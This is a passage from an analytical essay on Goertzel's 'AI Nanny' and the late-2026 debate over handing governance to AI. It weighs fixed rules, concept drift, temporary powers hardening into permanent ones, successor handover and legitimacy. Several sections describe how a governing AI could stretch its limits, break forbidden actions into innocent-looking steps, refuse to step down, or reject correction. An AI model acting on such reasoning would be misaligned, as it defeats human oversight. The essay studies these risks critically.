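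A fixed rule also stays in force when the risk estimate is correctly revised. Suppose research establishes that the technology's true risk is 0.01%. The expected loss is then 800,000 lives, and keeping the ban causes a net loss of 9.2 million lives. The AI could know this and would still have to enforce the ban.

Goertzel faced a version of this complaint, that if people worked out how to build a safe superintelligence 20 years into his 200-year term, they would have to wait another 180. He accepted this and replied that a little patience is a virtue, because nobody would die in the meantime if the Nanny was working well. His reply depends on the Nanny having already ended disease and involuntary death without any of the technologies it bans. His mandate is to hand over *within* 200 years, so its wording would allow an earlier date.

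Builders could also fix only part of the calculation in advance, for example by forbidding the AI to approve anything whose estimated risk of killing everyone exceeds 0.01%, however many lives it would save. A new disease could then no longer lead the AI to lift the ban, but a mistaken estimate of the risk still could.

### Concepts that stop fitting the world

Fixed rules have a weakness because they depend on the concepts used to state them. In the discussion under Althaus's post, the commenter jimrandomh doubted that a ban on self-modification would fully protect the Nanny's goals, since its values could still drift "as the world, and the definitions it uses to parse the world, change".

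de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives a precise account of how this can happen. An agent's *ontology*, in his sense, is the model it uses to describe its environment, and its programmers define its goal in terms of that model. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may have no clear meaning there. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in the new model, which may not refer to them at all. The agent hasn't given up its goal, but it can no longer tell which states of the world would achieve it.

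De Blanc proposes a way to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old model, on which the agent's utility function is defined, and O₁ the new one. The translation goes as follows:

1. The agent looks for a function φ that matches each state of O₁ to states of O₀. The match can be uncertain, so φ gives probabilities, such as 70% for one old state and 30% for another.
2. It also looks for a function that goes in the opposite direction, from O₀ to O₁.
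3. It chooses the two functions so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as if it had never left the first model. The models should also agree about what the agent will observe.
4. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ matches to it.

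De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand on the rightmost one. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program tried ten random starting points and improved each by small steps. In its best result, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand only at the right end. The new middle square had no counterpart, so the program matched it to the old second square with a probability of 50.3% and to the old third square with a probability of 49.6%.

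The goal survived because it concerned an end of the corridor, which the agent could recognize in both models. A rule about an interior square would carry over less accurately. If the agent had been forbidden to stand on the second of the four squares, the same translation would fully prohibit the second of the five squares and half prohibit the middle one. An agent that weighs penalties against gains could then enter the middle square for half the original penalty, although nobody had relaxed the rule and the translation was the best one the program found.

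Several of the Nanny's restraints seem to depend on terms that could become unclear over time. At launch, an engineer could point to the computers whose general intelligence must not grow rapidly. A century later, the Nanny might rely on thousands of specialised programs, none of them generally intelligent, and it would be unclear whether improvements to them counted as growth in general intelligence. "A strong majority of humans" would also become unclear if some people lived as software and could copy themselves.

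Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the inputs are only a proxy for what people care about in the outside world, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces them. For example, a Nanny that aimed only at never receiving an alarm could disconnect the alarms.

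A better answer for defenders of stability is that the old and new models describe the same world, so they should agree about most things. People who learn quantum physics still know how to use a thermostat. De Blanc's method relies on this similarity to translate a goal from one model to another, and he suggests doing this before anyone switches the agent on. The programmers would define the goal in a model they understood, and a program would extend it to a family of models that the agent might later adopt. The programmers could then inspect the doubtful cases, provided that the family included the right model. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical to compute for large models.

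The fresh copies that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes would also help less here than with ordinary drift, because a copy from launch day still has the old concepts. Someone would have to describe the new situation to it in those concepts, which requires the translation that is in doubt.

### Policing stronger rivals

One of Goertzel's critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself. Goertzel answered that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than the people building that technology, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimps.

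This answer is convincing for the early years of the Nanny's rule. A person can supervise chimps for decades without becoming more intelligent because chimps, unlike humans, do not pass on better tools to each generation. Goertzel himself assumes that advancing technology lets small groups do more damage with fewer resources and that monitoring becomes harder. Over 200 years, the people the Nanny supervised would keep getting better equipment, while its inhibition held it to slow growth. Concern for their welfare would give it a good reason to interpret "slow" as generously as it could. If the Nanny increased its computing power by 2% a year, which hardly anyone would call rapid, it would have more than 50 times as much by the end of its term.

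The Nanny could also become more powerful without becoming more intelligent, by adding cameras, robots and inspectors. Nothing on Goertzel's list limits how many it can have. The closest thing to a limit is the Nanny's inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose, but people who had just escaped an engineered plague might welcome more cameras.

In Goertzel's defence, the Nanny only has to find a rival project while people less intelligent than itself still control it, so it need not be stronger than the finished rival. It could also ban every AI better than itself, as the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* might, so that no rival got close enough to force it to grow. This would work as long as building a dangerous system took enough time or equipment for the Nanny to notice. Goertzel's second premise gives some reason to expect that building one will take less of both.

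The Nanny might not start out ahead of other AI systems. A reader commenting on Goertzel's essay expected several human-level systems to appear at about the same time, some of them warlike, and saw no reason why the Nanny should be the most powerful. In that position, the Nanny would have a strong reason to grow quickly from its first weeks, before anyone knew how well its inhibitions worked.

### Temporary powers

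Goertzel wants the Nanny to protect people "not forever, but just for a while". Richard Kennaway, another commenter under Althaus's post, compared this to a bad habit of governments, which take temporary measures in an emergency and promise to repeal them when the time is right, though that time tends never to come. His example was the British income tax. By his account, Sir Robert Peel introduced it as a temporary measure in 1842, although he had opposed it before his party was elected in 1841. The tax still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

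Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long-term future, describes how a short hold on power can become permanent. In its example, the leaders of a world government can secure only ten years in office at first. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. After five periods they have ruled for 310 years, though they never had to plan beyond the next period. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The range of things they lock in can also grow over time. A world that starts by committing only to a few minimal moral norms might gradually lock in much more.

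Even a well-meaning ruler may want to stay in power. Forethought points out that power helps a ruler protect whatever it values, and that giving it up can seem reckless if somebody worse might take over. The argument is even stronger for a ruler that governs well. If the Nanny reached year 200 with the hard problems unsolved, the dangers that had justified its rule would still exist.

Exceptions to a rule can accumulate in a similar way. Suppose the Nanny may raise its intelligence quickly in an emergency. It does so once to stop a plague, then returns to its old level. The next time, the plague is only probable, and the time after that it is only possible. Each exception closely resembles the one before, and jimrandomh pointed out that an AI could split a highly objectionable action into innocent-looking pieces.

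The income tax is weaker evidence than it appears. The tax does lapse unless legislators vote for it again, and they have lawfully chosen to renew it. Legislators also want the revenue, whereas a well-built machine need not want anything for itself. Kennaway picked a measure that lasted, and a fair test would also count the temporary measures that ended on time. If anything, his example suggests that the builders should make the Nanny's powers lapse by default and let somebody other than the Nanny decide whether to renew them. The deadline would still put pressure on the people deciding if nothing was ready to take the Nanny's place.

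### The successor as a forbidden technology

In the discussion under Althaus's post, jimrandomh also noticed the conflict between the Nanny's ban on threatening technologies and its duty to install a more intelligent successor. People would have to do research and build prototypes before the successor could take over. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied that the ban would probably cover only "unauthorized/unsupervised advancement".

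With this amendment the two goals no longer contradict each other, because a licensed laboratory could work on the successor while the Nanny closed down all the others. But if the Nanny issues the licence, it decides when its own replacement is ready. The final prototypes would also be more intelligent than the Nanny, which would put it in the position of the chimps in Goertzel's comparison while it supervised them. For the handover to happen, the Nanny would have to license these prototypes and so allow the kind of project it exists to prevent.

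As the Nanny improved people's lives, its welfare calculation would increasingly favour refusing to hand over to a successor. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance that the successor would kill everyone, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Early in its term, it could weigh that loss against the many millions of people a successor might save from disease. Once the Nanny had ended disease, involuntary death and scarcity, a successor would have much less to offer. The Nanny could then stay in office past year 200 with entirely good intentions, unless its builders had made it unable to trade the deadline against welfare.

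The Nanny could try to avoid this problem by taking small steps. It could license a system only slightly more intelligent than itself, study it for years under tight restrictions, and then let it help judge the next. Much of the preparation might be theoretical and need no prototypes. Goertzel expects that after 200 years of protected research people would know far better what is possible. But small steps are safe only if the Nanny can trust each new system to judge the next, and it would still have to approve a successor whose choices it cannot foresee.

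Another commenter on Althaus's post, MinibearRex, also doubted that a Nanny would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence. If its builders can program goals into a machine more intelligent than humans, they could presumably build the successor almost immediately, and the 200 years would serve no purpose. If they cannot, they should not trust the goals they gave the Nanny.

### Small yearly risks over 200 years

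Most of these processes are slow, so the length of the Nanny's term matters a lot. Suppose a restraint has the same chance *p* of ending in any given year, whatever the cause. The chance that it lasts *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, the chance that it lasts 200 years is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it would probably end before the term did. For a 95% chance of lasting 200 years, the yearly chance of ending would have to be 1 − 0.95^(1/200), which is about 0.026%, or roughly one in 3,900.

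| Yearly chance that the restraint ends | Chance it lasts 20 years | Chance it lasts 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.026% | 99.5% | 95% |

Goertzel's Nanny has five restraints on itself. If each had a 95% chance of lasting and they failed independently, the chance that all five lasted would be 77%. To raise that to 95%, the builders would have to cut each restraint's yearly chance of failure to about 0.005%. A short term would be much easier to manage. Even with a 0.5% yearly chance of failure, a single restraint has a 95% chance of lasting ten years, which supports jimrandomh's advice to rely on such limits only briefly.

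People who think lock-in is feasible reject the assumption that the yearly chance of failure would stay constant. Forethought accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux so far but argues that the flux might stop. Past rulers died, could not determine their successors' values, and had to deal with rebellions, foreign rivals, natural disasters and unexpected inventions. Advanced AI could remove or weaken all of these obstacles. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. Escape velocity would also lower the yearly chance over time, because each secure period makes the next one more secure. If the chance began at 0.5% and halved every 20 years, the restraint would have about an 82% chance of lasting 200 years and almost the same chance of lasting forever, because the later risks would add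 up to so little.

I find this persuasive for a ruler's hold on power, but less so for the limits on the ruler. As the Nanny became harder to remove, the people who might object when it reinterpreted a restraint would have less influence over it. The yearly chance of a successful rebellion could fall while the chance of a loosened restraint rose, because the rule's concepts would be getting older and its exceptions more numerous. The stored copies and resets in *AGI and Lock-in* would make a loosened restraint less likely, but nobody has data on which effect would be stronger.

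### "God Hates Singletons"

Wolf Tivy makes a much broader claim in *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay in the magazine Palladium. He argues that any agent that took over the world (a "singleton") would stop being a single coherent agent and lose its values, however well its makers designed it.

Like de Blanc's, part of Tivy's case is about concepts, but Tivy thinks a value system undermines itself by succeeding. He writes that Americans had a clear idea of liberty in the 18th century, but that the idea has become ambiguous, futile or even harmful in a society that liberty helped to create. People cope with this by letting their values change, which a machine that must govern on their behalf according to fixed values could not do.

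Tivy then argues that the ruler itself would split into factions. A large agent needs specialised parts, just as a state needs an army, intelligence agencies and industries. It also needs to explore different plans, and some are too big to compare on paper. Choosing between a more industrial and a more ecological technology, in his example, would require building both. The parts then compete for space and resources, and their practical interests conflict even if they agree on ultimate values. He thinks only outside resistance makes the parts of a mind or a state work together. A singleton faces none, so its factions would compete, sometimes go to war, and discard any value that did not help them win.

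Finally, Tivy cites the halting problem and the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Tarski as signs that no consistent system of calculation can fully model its own consequences. He adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on agents that could approve their successors, spent about twenty years looking for provably stable agents and failed.

The mathematics is the weakest part of his case. A successor may be safe even if no agent can prove it, and people rely on many machines that nobody has proved safe. The institute's failure is evidence that such proofs are hard to find. The Palladium essay calls the theorems "suggestive", which is about right, but then draws the much stronger conclusion that stable values are "just impossible".

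Tivy's argument about factions draws on human institutions, whose members have careers and families to look after. Two copies of one AI with the same goal would have no such reason to fight over a budget. They might still disagree about where the money would do the most good, but they could try to settle that factual question by sharing evidence or voting. The ruler also wouldn't have to give weapons to the teams testing rival technologies. As Bostrom allowed, a singleton can leave most of life to competition and enforce only a few limits. Tivy accepts that agents can be approximately unified around practical needs, and preventing a technology from killing everyone seems to be one. The danger that justifies the Nanny might therefore provide the outside pressure that he says a singleton lacks, at least while the singleton's parts still took that danger seriously.

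His remaining argument, about concepts, is I think his strongest. It applies most to a ruler that allows rapid progress. Tivy himself recommends slowing AI down so that people have more time to adapt, and a Nanny that held back the most disruptive technologies would slow the changes that make its own concepts obsolete. Forethought also reads the American example differently, counting the liberal values of the Constitution as having lasted more than two centuries "in modified but recognisable form". Both readings could be true, but even if an ideal of liberty modified that much may be good enough for a free country, a similar change to the limit on the Nanny's intelligence might allow exactly what its builders had feared.

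*Will World Government Rot?* is about whether global governance would decay, as firms, empires, software and legal systems tend to, or keep innovating and growing, as open fields of competition do. A governing AI would be software that enforces laws over something like an empire, so it resembles the systems that tend to decay. Decay doesn't always loosen rules, though. One of the essay's examples is nuclear power, where strong regulation greatly raised costs and held the industry back. A decaying Nanny might tighten its restraints on everyone else while those on itself loosened.

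Tivy also doesn't say how quickly control would decay, only that even a superintelligent dictator would "eventually" lose it. A singleton that fell apart after a thousand years would confirm his claim, but it would have lasted long enough to complete the Nanny's 200-year term.

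## The dispute over whether an AI should govern at all

Even if the Nanny's builders solved every problem described so far, and the machine kept all five restraints on itself until it stepped down, some people would still object to being ruled by it. They might compare it to a stranger who takes over a family's bank account without asking and then doubles their savings. He had no right to take over the account, even though the family can't fault his results.

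An AI ruler is *reliable* if it would govern well and keep to its limits. It is *legitimate* if it has the right to make decisions that bind everyone, for example because the people it governs have authorised it and can withdraw that authority. An elected government can be legitimate but incompetent. Tests and a long record of good conduct would be evidence that a machine is reliable, but they would not give it a right to rule. The public argument about handover in late 2026 concerned both reliability and legitimacy, and it is often hard to tell which a participant had in mind.

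### Government as a service

Supporters of handover think aligned AIs in positions of authority might serve human interests better than human politicians do. They take a liberal view of the state as a provider of services such as public order, redistribution and coordination. Most people would let a robot collect their rubbish if it did the job more safely and cleanly than a human crew. On this view, if a robot legislator also did a better job, it is not obvious why only humans should legislate. Supporters suspect that people who find the idea repugnant see the state as the expression of a people's identity, and so think its leader must belong to that people.

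Their other argument is gloomier, because it begins with a danger that AI itself creates for democracy:

1. A president who wanted to become a dictator would need workers to keep the economy running and soldiers to enforce his orders.
2. Most workers and soldiers believe in democratic rule, so he can expect them to resist if he goes too far.
3. Powerful AI will probably replace both groups, and a would-be dictator could help that along.
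4. A few people who commanded the AIs could then seize power, because they would no longer depend on anyone who might refuse.

Dividing command among several officials would not remove the danger. If the president, the speaker of the legislature and the heads of the armed forces all had to approve every order, those few people could conspire to rule as an oligarchy. In principle, a majority of voters could approve each order with private digital keys, but supporters of handover doubt that any state would adopt such a system. They conclude that AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy, as human soldiers are now, and should refuse orders to overthrow it, which would make democracy's survival depend on the values of machines.

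This argument compares two risks, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the officials who command an AI army have a 1% chance each year of using it to seize power. Over 50 years, the chance that they do so at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An AI army loyal to democracy would replace that repeated risk with the risk that its builders gave it the wrong values. If the chance that they did is 10%, handover becomes the safer choice only after ten years. If the army's values also have a 0.5% chance of drifting and going wrong in each later year, handover becomes safer only after about 21 years, and at 1% a year it never does. The case for handover therefore depends on the long-term stability that the earlier arguments about goal preservation and drift left in doubt.

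### Soldiers, presidents and representatives

Supporters of handover have described several forms that it could take, which differ in how much people would still decide.

An army of AIs loyal to democracy is among the weakest forms of AI government, since humans would still make the laws and the AIs would only refuse to help a tyrant. But the army would occasionally, if rarely, have to decide who is a tyrant. Suppose two candidates both claim to have won an election, each has the support of a court, and each orders the army to remove the other. Human soldiers have faced choices like this, and they could split or hesitate. Identical AI soldiers would probably all reach the same conclusion, and nobody could overrule it.

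A more ambitious proposal is to amend the constitution so that an AI can run for president. Voters would choose between four ordinary politicians and an AI that is smarter than all of them, cannot lie, wants nothing for itself, consults wiser people when it is unsure, and agrees with the voters on policy more than its rivals do. Supporters of handover think many people would call the example a trick and assume that the AI has a hidden flaw. Because these supporters consider current politicians so bad, they would rather ask whether anyone should reject such a candidate simply because it is a machine.

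The example is useful because it assumes the AI is reliable and leaves only its legitimacy to argue about. Real voters could not assume that. They would know the candidate mainly through its developer's tests and a campaign it might run with superhuman skill, and the company that trained it would in effect have chosen the nominee. In the AI's favour, an elected president has a fixed term that voters can decline to renew, which gives them more control than people would have under Goertzel's Nanny.

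A third arrangement would give every citizen a personal AI representative. People would train theirs by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a political commentator and the points on which they disagree. It would vote as they would if they were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating, and they could override it on any issue. This might fix a weakness of direct democracy, which is that voters lack the time to read what they are voting on. In California, where citizens vote directly on many measures, a special interest could propose an "End Homelessness Act" that spends one cent on homelessness and hides $10 billion for itself near the end. An AI representative would catch this because it would read every clause.

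The difficulty is in the phrase "better informed". A representative that copies its citizen's opinions repeats his mistakes, but one that corrects them may vote for something he opposes, on the ground that he would support it if he knew more. The Nanny faces the same problem when it estimates what a strong majority of humans would oppose. Representatives could also share errors. If most of them came from one developer and a fault moved 3% of all votes from one side to the other, a measure that should have passed by 52% to 48% would fail by 49% to 51%, and few citizens would notice anything odd about their own representative.

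### Whether superintelligence ends democracy anyway

Some writers who do not recommend handover think that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would end liberal democracy by default even if it were perfectly aligned. Liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no person or group can defeat everyone else, but whoever controlled the first superintelligence could. If a military research agency in a democratic country built it and the head of the project decided to take over, the president could order the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. The legislature could pass a law requiring the agency to surrender the system, but it would have even fewer means than the president to enforce it. So it would matter little whether a democracy or a dictatorship built superintelligence first, because democracy would survive only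 if the person in control allowed it to.

These writers see two ways the balance might last. Progress could be slow enough, and control of AI spread widely enough, that no new generation of systems could overpower all copies of the one before. This is difficult because the most capable systems require enormous, expensive computers, and because spreading dangerous systems makes misuse more likely.

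Alternatively, the superintelligence could protect democracy and refuse orders to abolish it. Its builders would have to make it reject some corrections, including some of their own, since otherwise the head of the project could retrain it. An AI that rejects correction will also keep any mistake its builders made. If they defined democracy too narrowly, it might resist a reform that nearly everyone wanted, and it might prevent people from ever replacing liberal democracy with a better system not yet invented. Lawmakers would have to settle the training rules before the system was powerful enough to make the law irrelevant.

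The argument assumes that one system would get far enough ahead to defeat every other AI and every human institution. If several systems of similar strength had different owners, those owners might keep one another in check. But if the assumption holds, people could no longer choose between handover and ordinary democratic politics. They would have to rely on the restraint of whoever was in control, human or machine.

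### The old argument against guardians

The idea that the wise should rule long predates AI. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the American political scientist Robert Dahl called it *guardianship*, meaning rule by a minority who are specially qualified to govern. Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example. Would-be guardians claim to know what is good for the public, to have the virtue to pursue it, and to know how to achieve it. Dahl thought they could not justify these claims.

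A well-built AI would be a stronger candidate for guardian than any of the humans Dahl had in mind. It could have far more technical knowledge, and if Goertzel is right that machines need not be selfish, it might also have the virtue a guardian needs. Dahl's doubts about virtue would then become doubts about whether the AI's builders had succeeded in building it in.

Dahl's objection about moral knowledge is harder for an AI to overcome. He denied that anyone has a science of the public good whose conclusions can be demonstrated like those of physics. Political decisions usually involve choosing between goods and deciding which risks are worth taking, and technical expertise does not qualify anyone to make those choices for others. For example, a technology might save 10 million lives but carry a 0.1% risk of killing all 8 billion people. An AI might estimate both numbers better than anyone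 else, but it could not learn from them whether people ought to accept the gamble, and two well-informed people might reasonably disagree.

A defender of handover could reply that the AI would find out what people want and give each person's wishes proper weight. But if 60% of the population would take the gamble and 40% would rather die than see others take it, the AI would still need a rule for combining these preferences, and different rules give different answers. Elected legislatures also combine preferences imperfectly, but the losing side can campaign to change both the decision and the rule.

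Dahl distinguished between delegating decisions to experts and giving up final control. A patient who takes a doctor's advice can later reject it or see another doctor, so he remains in charge even though he knows less medicine. By this standard, using the personal representatives is delegation, because citizens can override them. Electing an AI president is also delegation, as long as the elections remain free. Handing control to the Nanny is not delegation, because nobody can dismiss it for up to two centuries.

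Dahl also valued self-government because people develop moral judgement and a sense of responsibility partly by taking part in decisions that bind them. This complicates Goertzel's plan, which depends on humanity maturing while the Nanny is in charge. After 200 years, nobody alive would have experience of making decisions about dangerous technology, but people would have to judge whether the Nanny had chosen a suitable successor, or whether to renew its term.

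### Checks inside and outside a ruler

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, argues in a July 2026 essay, *All Watched Over*, that no single entity should be in charge or have a monopoly on intelligence, whether it is a company, a government or an AI. He thinks developers should train good character into their models, but that good character cannot replace the democratic process. His example is the United States, which he thinks thrived for 250 years because of its checks and balances, even though not all its presidents were saints or geniuses.

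Barak takes the dangers of AI seriously but is wary of using them to justify concentrating power. Soviet spies did operate in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency, whose mass surveillance Edward Snowden exposed, was dealing with real terrorists. In hindsight, he thinks, neither threat was worth the loss of freedom. These examples are relevant to an AI whose authority is justified by the need to prevent catastrophe, but they are less decisive than he suggests. Spies and terrorists can do great harm without ending civilisation, and people can restore freedoms after a decade of excessive surveillance. Waiting to find out whether a threat justified restrictions would be much riskier with a technology that could kill everyone.

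Barak also admits that power over AI is becoming more concentrated. Companies make AI more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity, so only the few organisations that can pay for these have the strongest systems. He wants developers to build AI to distribute power from the start, and he believes people and legislators can still choose this, but he does not describe the technical or legal means.

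Bostrom is more specific about what the world loses without independent societies. A state that adopts a ruinous economic policy may fall behind its competitors. Its people can emigrate, other states can intervene, and foreign inventions can gradually reach it. Reformers can point to a flourishing neighbour as proof that an alternative works. None of these corrections would be available under a bad singleton, because no society would exist outside it.

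This applies even to a singleton with good intentions. Suppose the Nanny bans a medical technology because it wrongly believes the technology could produce a deadly plague. If independent countries existed, one of them might use the technology safely for 30 years, and the Nanny would have evidence of its mistake. Under a worldwide ban, nobody can produce that evidence. The ban could therefore last indefinitely, even if the Nanny reviewed it honestly every year.

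Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself. The Nanny could let regions choose their own taxes, schools and courts, and people could compare the results. It could not do the same for a technology that might kill everyone, because one region's experiment would endanger all the others. People would therefore have the most trouble using comparisons to check the restraints on development, which are the reason for having a Nanny.

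### What Anthropic's critics and Amodei disagreed about

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said many people in the AI industry share an intuition that machines will inevitably take over most important decisions, though they do not agree that this is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He called this intuition the "silent consensus" and urged his audience to reject it. The following month he published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website as his own view and not necessarily the company's.

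The dispute over Anthropic was partly about the difference between predicting that humans will hand authority to AI and wanting them to, which are easily confused. On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. Critics said that giving up this power would put humanity on a slippery slope to losing its free will.

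According to Mills, proponents reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control looks irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics prove them safer than human drivers. But a passenger in a self-driving car still picks the destination and can sell the car, so evidence that AI is more reliable would not settle who should choose a society's goals.

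Mills also cited an Anthropic slide, several years old and revealed in a lawsuit, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase appeared in brackets in a question about the company's vision for the coming years, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's current plans. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued publicly for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

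Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said he would have advocated it openly if he believed in it. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that it does, but thinks people should reject autocracy even if the claim is true, because they should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

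If Amodei is right, no evidence of good performance could justify the Nanny, because it is designed to trade some self-determination for security against dangerous technology, and he says people should never make that trade.

He considers the automation of particular tasks separately, and his view of it is mixed. AI that drives cars, designs cancer drugs or writes software could save many lives, but it might also put people out of work too quickly. He is most cautious about AI that builds its own successors, because it could improve faster than people can control or adjust to. He repeated Anthropic's statement from early November that it does not think Claude could safely create successive frontier models entirely by itself, if people no longer really supervised or understood the work. That statement is about reliability, and it would allow Claude to do much of the work under supervision.

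Five days later he announced a small rule of the same kind. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic accepted this restraint itself, and people at the company can enforce it, whereas Goertzel would place the inhibition inside the Nanny.

Amodei's denial and the Axios report conflict less than the quarrel suggested, because employees can hold a view that their chief executive rejects, and Axios had reported a much milder idea than the surrender of free will. Castro observed that the AI industry finds it increasingly difficult to separate the question of whether machines should govern people from that of how much work machines should do on their own. Some of Amodei's earlier remarks show why. According to Mills, he said in February that people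 would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, which could mean anything from an operating theatre to a national power grid. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to classify as a proposal for AI that only carries out tasks. In it, he suggests that AI systems might one day distribute resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding in humans, perhaps based on human values. Barak compares this to a parent who provides for children and decides how to reward or punish them, and he finds it close to benevolent dictatorship. He acknowledges that Amodei was describing one possibility and stressed his uncertainty. Still, an AI that decided everyone's income could come to govern without anyone having voted for it, because it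 would control something like taxation, one of the powers Bostrom uses to define a singleton.

None of the executives in the dispute defended rule by AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman both spoke out against giving up human control. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human agency for commercial and political advantage while selling much the same products as he does. Amodei had a commercial interest too, since Anthropic had gone public the week before (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

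At the end of November, Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI took a more concrete position in *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. The limit will mean little until somebody specifies it, because they also called it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

### Consent and the power to take it back

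People may object to rule by AI even when it would make them richer and safer. The journalist Ezra Klein tested this intuition with a thought experiment for readers of the New York Times. Americans can press a red button that makes China the leading superpower, so far ahead that Americans can barely follow what is happening at the frontier of science and politics. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, wonderful entertainment and lives of ease without work, but they can never take back control. Klein points out that many technologists hope for an even more extreme version of this world, with AI in China's place.

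Anyone who refuses to press the button gives up wealth to keep control. Supporters of handover could object that using a foreign state in the example appeals to the nationalist feeling they criticise, and that China, unlike an aligned AI, would have interests of its own. A fairer version might replace China with a friendly guardian, but the choice would still be irreversible.

Ball's defence of human control also does not depend on AI being unreliable. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, published in The Harvard Salient, reports his argument that humans built civilisation and are therefore justified in continuing to control it. In his view, which he calls "human chauvinism", AIs may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. Having built something is a fairly weak reason for controlling it, though, since most people alive inherited civilisation, and few people think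 the descendants of a country's founders should rule its immigrants. The article criticises Ball for not explaining what is valuable about human life that would make human rule worth preserving. It adds that his remedies could restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few, which would replace the danger of rule by machines with that of a human monopoly.

Self-determination may be a firmer basis than history, but it leaves open whether a people could legitimately choose an AI ruler. Amodei holds that humans should keep making political decisions. That seems to rule out an AI president even if most voters wanted one, and a supporter of handover could call it undemocratic to deny them that choice. Defenders of Amodei's view could answer that people who vote for a ruler nobody can remove give up the right to vote for themselves and for everyone born later, who had no say in the decision.

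The legitimacy objection is much weaker against an AI that voters can dismiss. If a country elected an AI for four years and could reliably remove it afterwards, the AI would have roughly the authority of a human president. Goertzel's 200-year term would bind about seven generations who had never consented, even if everyone alive at launch had voted for it. The AI's legitimacy depends on whether people could remove it in practice, since a superintelligent president with a loyal AI army would leave office only if it, or its army, chose to respect the election result.

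Critics of the whole industry apply the argument from legitimacy to the companies themselves. If AI must answer to democratic processes, they say, voters should first have decided whether anyone may build machines meant to replace human labour. No public has voted on this. Amodei has called for joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he thinks may take years to set up, but he expects extremely powerful AI much sooner. An AI company that believes in legitimacy could accept this criticism and still go on building, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. This excuse resembles the case for the Nanny, because in both safety is a reason for acting before people have agreed.

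### Whether there is a stable alternative

Opponents of handover still have to explain how humans would keep control of systems far more intelligent than themselves. Some commentators who dislike handover think nobody has a good answer. They think every proposed alternative, except not building superintelligence at all, is either too unstable to last or worse than handover, such as a small group of people ruling the world through obedient AIs. They accuse AI companies of having no plan beyond improving their safety methods and promising something democratic later.

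The instability comes from competition. Suppose two companies use equally capable AIs, and one requires a human to approve each important decision while the other lets its AI act alone. The cautious company might take a day to make a choice that its rival makes in a second. If the AI is usually right, the cautious company loses customers until it drops the requirement or fails. Armies would be under even more pressure, because a slow decision could lose a war. Humans might therefore give up control one decision at a time, even if everyone would prefer that they stay in charge.

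Barak replies that people still have a choice under competition, since legislators can decide how much efficiency to give up for autonomy. Many countries accept slower construction in return for safer buildings. Such rules work because a government can enforce them on every builder within its borders. No government can do so for every company and army in the world, and a country that restrained its own AI might fear falling behind one that did not. A decision not to build superintelligence would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to enforce it on every state and company capable of building it, which is the job Goertzel wanted to give to the Nanny.

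## Proposals to enforce restraint without an all-powerful governor

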